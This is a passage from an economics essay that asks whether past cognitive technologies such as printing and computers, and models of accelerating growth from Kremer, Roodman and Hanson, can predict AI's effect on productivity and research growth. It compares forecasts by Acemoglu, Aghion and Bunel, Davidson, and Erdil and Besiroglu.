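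An older objection is that nobody counted all the benefits of earlier inventions either. A family that got running water in 1900 no longer had to carry buckets from a well, and the water bill reflected little of what that was worth to them.

### Gains that were simply small

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the car, running water, antibiotics and a few other inventions changed almost everything about daily life between 1870 and 1970, whereas computers changed mainly entertainment, communication and office work. He estimates that productivity grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1.03 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, then fell to 0.40 per cent. He thinks offices had done most of what they could with computers by about 2005, and that the smartphone changed how people spent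 their leisure more than how they worked.

The dates fit this explanation well, and it doesn't depend on unmeasured gains. But Gordon has been wrong about computers before. In 2000 he argued that much of the recovery in productivity growth was a temporary effect of the boom, but output per hour kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and for three years after it. Small gains so far also don't rule out larger ones later. Steam's gains were small in 1830 too, and its largest contribution was still to come.

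### Level effects or a growth effect?

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would have been. Growth returned to its earlier rate after 2004, so this looks like a one-time rise in the level of output per hour, spread over a decade. The burst of growth from electricity in the 1920s and the telegraph cable's effect on the cotton trade look similar, though on different scales.

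The same figures may also mean that new technologies kept growth from slowing. Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, both before and after the arrival of electricity and computers. If each technology raises growth only for a time, growth can stay steady only if a new one takes over as the last one fades. Information technology supplied half of the growth in output per hour between 1974 and 1990. Without it, growth might have been the slowest in a century, although some of the money spent on computers would have gone into other machines.

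Britain's growth rose permanently in the nineteenth century, and steam power contributed to the rise. But even at its peak, steam's measured contribution was under 0.4 percentage points. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'" more than rapid productivity growth at the time.

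Computers could still have made growth permanently faster by helping people find new ideas. Researchers use them to store data, run simulations and read each other's papers within minutes. Nearly every laboratory in rich countries had them by 2004, but by Gordon's figures productivity grew more slowly over the next ten years than in any other period he measures after 1920. Computers may have kept growth from being even slower, but nobody has shown that they made it permanently faster.

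## How far can these cases predict the effect of a new cognitive technology such as AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that can write text and code, answer questions and carry out some research tasks, is the latest technology that people expect to speed up progress. Using printing or computers to predict its effect requires an account of how a better research tool leads to growth. The standard equation for ideas, research effort multiplied by research productivity, provides that account if it allows for ideas getting harder to find. It explains why a better tool usually gives a one-time gain and when it could give more.

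### Doubling research productivity

Let A be the stock of useful knowledge, measured by how productive it makes an economy, and R the amount of research effort. Knowledge then grows at the rate

g = d × R^a × A^(−b)

Here d is research productivity at a given state of knowledge, and a better press, library or computer raises it. The exponent a measures how much discovery rises with the number of researchers. If a is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, and if a is less than 1, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If b is 3, doubling A cuts the growth the same researchers can achieve to an eighth.

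If a new tool doubles d, growth doubles at once. Knowledge then accumulates faster, so new ideas become harder to find sooner. The boost to growth has worn off by the time A is 2^(1/b) times as large as it would otherwise have been, because A^b is then twice as large, which cancels the doubling of d. With b at 3, that factor is 1.26. Once the boost has worn off, knowledge grows at its old rate, which depends on how fast research effort grows.

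The table shows the effect of such a tool in a modern economy and in a slow-growing one like seventeenth-century England's. It assumes that b is 3 and that research effort grows just fast enough that it would have sustained the old rate without the tool.

| Years after the tool arrives | Growth per year, if it was 1.5% | Gain in knowledge | Growth per year, if it was 0.2% | Gain in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
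| 0 | 3.0% | 0% | 0.40% | 0% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 17% | 0.36% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 24% | 0.32% | 8% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 26% | 0.28% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 26% | 0.22% | 22% |

A tool that raises research productivity has most of its effect within fifty years in the modern economy but takes centuries in a slow-growing one, because ideas get harder to find with each discovery, not with each year. A press that doubled research productivity in 1500 would have added only about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth over the next century, too little to show up in the English figures.

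The best-known estimate of b comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided American spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Each researcher therefore produced about a forty-first as much growth as before, a fall of about 5 per cent a year. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of productivity gives a b of 3.4 for the whole economy. With that value, doubling d eventually produces a gain of 23 per cent.

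The value of b varies widely between fields. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but density grew 35 per cent a year, so b for chips is only 0.2. At that value, a tool that doubled d would eventually make chips 32 times denser than they would have been without it. For maize, the higher of two estimates of b is 7.2, and at that value the same tool would raise yields by only 10 per cent.

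The fall in measured research productivity may have other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more research to defend their market position, which would lower the measure even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether a fixed number of researchers should be expected to raise productivity by a fixed percentage. A different benchmark would change what it means for ideas to get "harder" to find, but not the table, which is about percentage growth.

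A tool can raise growth permanently if it keeps improving. If b is 3, raising the growth rate permanently by 1.5 percentage points requires d to rise by an extra 4.5 per cent every year, which means doubling about every fifteen years. The printing press hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. Computers improved much faster than 4.5 per cent a year, but they sped up only some research tasks.

### When the tool does research itself

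The printing press helped scholars do their work, whereas a tool that does research itself can affect progress differently, because better research may then produce more of the tool.

Suppose that every 1 per cent rise in knowledge raises research effort by k per cent. Growth is then proportional to A^(ak − b). If ak is smaller than b, the gain from a new tool still fades, but more slowly. If ak is larger than b, each discovery makes the next one come sooner, and growth keeps speeding up even if no more tools are invented.

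In an ordinary economy k is modest, about 1.5. When knowledge rises by 10 per cent, output rises by perhaps 15 per cent once firms have added machinery to match. If society spends a constant share of output on research, research also rises by 15 per cent. If a is 1 and b is 3, growth still returns to its old rate after d doubles, but knowledge ends up 59 per cent higher, compared with 26 per cent without the extra research.

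AI could raise k in two ways. The extra output could buy more computers, and more efficient AI programs could let each computer do the work of more researchers. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a program as soon as it has a computer available to run it.

Research on AI programs is the simplest case. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so k is 1 before anyone buys new hardware. The feedback sustains itself if a is larger than b. A field with a b as low as that of chips would easily meet this condition, while one with a b of 3 would fall far short. So one field could sustain its own acceleration while the economy around it stays slow. But the calculation leaves out experiments. If researchers have to wait for computers to finish a trial, doubling the number of researchers adds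 little, and a is far below 1.

### Growth that has sped up for millennia

This kind of feedback has a precedent in Malthusian economies, where better technology leads to more people, some of whom invent things. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model from these two steps. In the simplest version, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and ideas don't get harder to find, so a is 1, b is 0 and R is the whole population. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. Since technology limits population, the growth rate of population is also proportional to its size.

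Growth whose rate rises with population is much faster than exponential growth, which has a constant rate. Kremer's figures for world population run from a million years ago to 1990. Population grew by about 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, when it was 5 million; by 0.25 per cent in 1500, when it was 425 million; and by 2 per cent in 1960, when it was 3 billion. When Kremer estimated the power of population to which the growth rate was proportional, he got 1.03 in one version and between 0.9 and 1.4 in the others.

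The model predicts accelerating growth only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If land earns a third of output, as Kremer assumes in one example, growth is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − b/3, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the power is two-thirds and growth still accelerates. If b is 3, the power is zero and the acceleration disappears. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern United States is just above 3. If capital can also accumulate and land earns only a tenth of output, the threshold rises to 10. Whether the model predicts that growth accelerated through history therefore depends on b and land's share of output, and nobody can measure either for the ancient world.

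Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. Each region then had to rely almost entirely on its own inventions. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster.

In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The four inhabited regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

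The regions in this test differed in more than size. The Old World had more of the plants and animals that farmers could domesticate. Writing arose in the two largest regions but not in Australia or Tasmania, so a theory in which writing drives progress would predict much the same ranking.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a related idea to world output instead of population. Using figures since 10,000 BCE and allowing for random shocks such as epidemics, he estimated that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of world output would then raise its growth rate by 46 per cent. If the equation is extended into the future, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

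Roodman treats his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources. When he adds resources that growth uses up, output collapses in one simulation. His theoretical argument is more useful. If labour, capital and technology all depend on output, doubling the economy doubles labour and capital and also improves technology, so output more than doubles. Growth then accelerates even if research yields less and less. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate.

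Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the same kind of data with three separate periods of steady growth. A version revised in 2000 estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode, which was still taking over. Growth in each mode was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson bases that figure on three earlier jumps, one of which is the evolution of larger animal brains.

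Hanson does not give writing or printing its own growth mode. He dates the start of farming's dominance to about 4900 BCE, some 1,600 years before the first written tablets. But he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, close to the recent doubling time of world output, and tentatively suggests that the industrial mode may rest on networks of specialists who share written knowledge. A post by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, also lists the printing press and the web among the ideas that help other ideas spread. In these models, writing and printing are part of the general acceleration, and nobody has estimated how much they added to it.

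### Can the early data bear this?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's estimates between 10,000 and 400 BCE seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and a one-time change fits the evidence at least as well.

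The figures for the year 1 CE show how fragile the trend is. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.038 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.061 per cent from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 per cent larger than the 170 million in the data, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, so growth slowed down. An error of that size is entirely possible. Comparing datasets is a weaker check than it seems, because What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, and both draw on the 1978 atlas for their early populations.

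Kremer anticipated part of this objection, noting that the atlas's compilers seem to have assumed that population rose after an invention and then levelled off, which would hide a steady acceleration rather than create one. This fairly answers the charge that the result is circular, but it doesn't show that the figures are accurate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data between 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and because a series of separate growth modes needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same history. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was under way. Part of the population surge may have come from American crops such as maize and potatoes reaching the Old World.

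Roodman made a different objection in the comments under Garfinkel's essay. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was strictly proportional to size, but growth eventually becomes explosive if the rate is proportional to any positive power of size, including 0.55. Hanson's separate growth modes have much the same result if new ones keep arriving. Garfinkel also ran a regression on population before 1700 that allowed other powers, and it gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, and positive powers, so the data can't tell the theories apart.

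The dispute matters for printing because it affects the estimate of b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Roodman infers that ideas have not clearly become harder to find over the very long run, which puts b near zero, far below the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues found for the years since 1930. If b were zero, a press that doubled research productivity would have permanently doubled the growth rate of knowledge. The early data can't settle the value of b, so they offer little help with this question.

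World population growth peaked in the 1960s, as richer families chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors as it once did. A reader's comment on *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* argues that AI programs that can copy themselves would remove the limit that population now puts on growth. This argument depends on how AI might work, not on the figures for 5000 BCE.

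### The earlier findings as annual rates

The measured cases provide stronger evidence, and dividing each gain in log points by the years it took makes them comparable.

| Case | Total gain (log points) | Years | Points of growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing: Western Europe's output, through larger cities | 0.004 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.004 to 0.01 |
| Printing: size of cities with an early press | 0.19 | 100 | 0.19 |
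| Atlantic telegraph cable: American income | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2, then none |
| Carnegie libraries: local patents | 0.07 to 0.10 | 20 | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| Steam at its peak: British income per person, 1850–70 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Electricity: American income per person, 1899–1929 | 0.17 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Computers: American output per hour, 1974–2012 | 0.35 | 38 | 0.9 |

Only five of the rows describe whole economies, because the others measure patents or city populations rather than national income. Those five range from almost nothing to just under 1 percentage point of growth a year, though computers reached about 1.5 points during their best nine years. The last three rows are gross contributions, so they are probably too high. Writing has no row because nobody has measured its effect on growth.

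A forecaster who had only this table would expect an important new cognitive technology to add between a few hundredths of a percentage point and 1.5 points a year to national growth, for one to four decades. That range is uncertain. The table includes steam and electricity, which aren't cognitive technologies, because economists have measured their effects well. Historians also study the technologies that turned out to matter. Nobody has written a growth study of microfilm, for example, which librarians once expected to transform research. Including such cases would lower the table's average.

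The cases are even less informative about the chance of a lasting rise in growth. No study has shown that writing, printing, the telegraph, the computer or the internet permanently raised a country's growth rate. By a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n trials without a success, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 in n + 2, so these five technologies give 1 in 7. But the data for writing and printing were too poor to reveal a lasting effect, and the studies of the telegraph covered only trade. If the computer and the internet count together as the only proper trial, the chance is 1 in 3. The rule also assumes that all trials are alike, which people who expect more from AI deny.

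### What forecasters take from history

The best-known forecast of a small effect from AI is the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used the same growth accounting that makes the direct gain from cheaper books look tiny. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of work, weighted by pay, and that firms would find it profitable to use for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6 per cent of all work. Cost savings of about 14 per cent on this 4.6 per cent would raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the figure to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

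Acemoglu's result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If firms used AI profitably for half of all work and saved 40 per cent on it, the same multiplication would give 20 per cent over ten years, or 1.8 points a year, which is more than any figure in the table. He took his savings from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. He also left out any effect on scientific discovery, because he thought a large one was unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore omits the research equation, which contains most of what distinguishes AI from an ordinary labour-saving machine.

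Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), estimated AI's effect by assuming it would follow the path of an earlier technology. If it matches the digital wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and if it matches electricity in the 1920s, about 1.3 points. They also repeated Acemoglu's calculation with their own reading of the evidence and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. Their historical figures are near the top of the table because they chose the best decades of the two most successful technologies.

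Other forecasters expect AI to break the pattern. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate, and put the chance of it by 2050 at about one half. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by her colleague Tom Davidson, examines whether economics rules out such growth. His main argument is the feedback described above. If AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research, then an economy can build labour as it builds machinery, and can use its output to increase all its inputs.

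In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found three main reasons to expect growth about ten times faster: a workforce that can expand with investment, the rapid growth of computing power, and the one-time jump in output from automating many jobs at once. They weighed these against regulation, shortages of physical inputs and the possibility that automation comes slowly. They judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it.

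These arguments depend little on the historical growth curves. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky says the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though the evidence is ambiguous, and discusses how the case for AI's importance changes if that picture is wrong. Someone who rejects Kremer's data entirely can still accept that machine researchers would create a feedback loop.

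### More code, fewer finished programs

By 2026 there was evidence from people who had used AI at work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software developers and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article on the study adds that downloads did not rise to match.

This gap could arise because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 days of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 days shrink to 13, the release takes 77 days, and the team can finish 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only 56 per cent more. Something similar happened with electric motors, whose main gains came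 only when factory owners rearranged the rest of the work.

Developers may also have put the extra code into projects few people wanted, which would explain the downloads. Download counts are an imperfect measure of value, and an early study can't show what happens once teams reorganise. But AI tools have spread fastest in software, so a gain of 30 per cent there is a useful check on forecasts for the rest of research.

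### Is AI like a printing press?

There is a good case for comparing AI with these earlier technologies. Much of what people do with AI lowers Mokyr's access costs. A chatbot can tell a dyer that a recipe exists, find it and explain it. Like a cheap book, it can also give him a bad recipe that looks like a good one. The press made books abundant long before it visibly changed output, and its effects depended on skills, rulers and customers that printers did not control. AI users also need data, permission, equipment and somebody to check the work. The software study shows a similar pattern, with a large increase in what the technology made easier to produce and a modest change in what people finally receive.

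One argument against predicting AI's effect from the printing press is that the press copied arguments people had already worked out, while AI systems can produce new code, experiments and proofs. Developers are also improving AI systems every year, so d may keep rising, as it never did with a sixteenth-century press. And there are now millions of researchers for AI to help, but there were few scholars in Gutenberg's time.

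How much these differences matter depends on how much of the research process still needs a person. The next table extends the software example to all research. The assumptions are that AI instantly does all the work that doesn't need a person, at no cost, that everyone adopts it at once, that b is 3 and that growth would otherwise be 1.5 per cent a year.

| Share of research work that still needs people | Rise in research productivity | Eventual gain in knowledge | Extra growth per year, first ten years |
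|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 1.3 times | 9% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2 times | 26% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 10 times | 115% | 4.8 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 364% | 12 points |

The first row matches the rise in software releases. The second is about as large as electricity's contribution in the 1920s, so the historical range is a sensible guide as long as people still do half the work of research. If people do less than a tenth of it, the numbers are outside that range. The numbers would be lower if adoption took decades, as it did with steam and electric motors, and higher if the extra output paid for more research.

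The table has no row for the case where no work is left for people, because research effort would then depend on how many machines the economy could build. The growing populations Kremer studied are a closer precedent for that case than Gutenberg's press.
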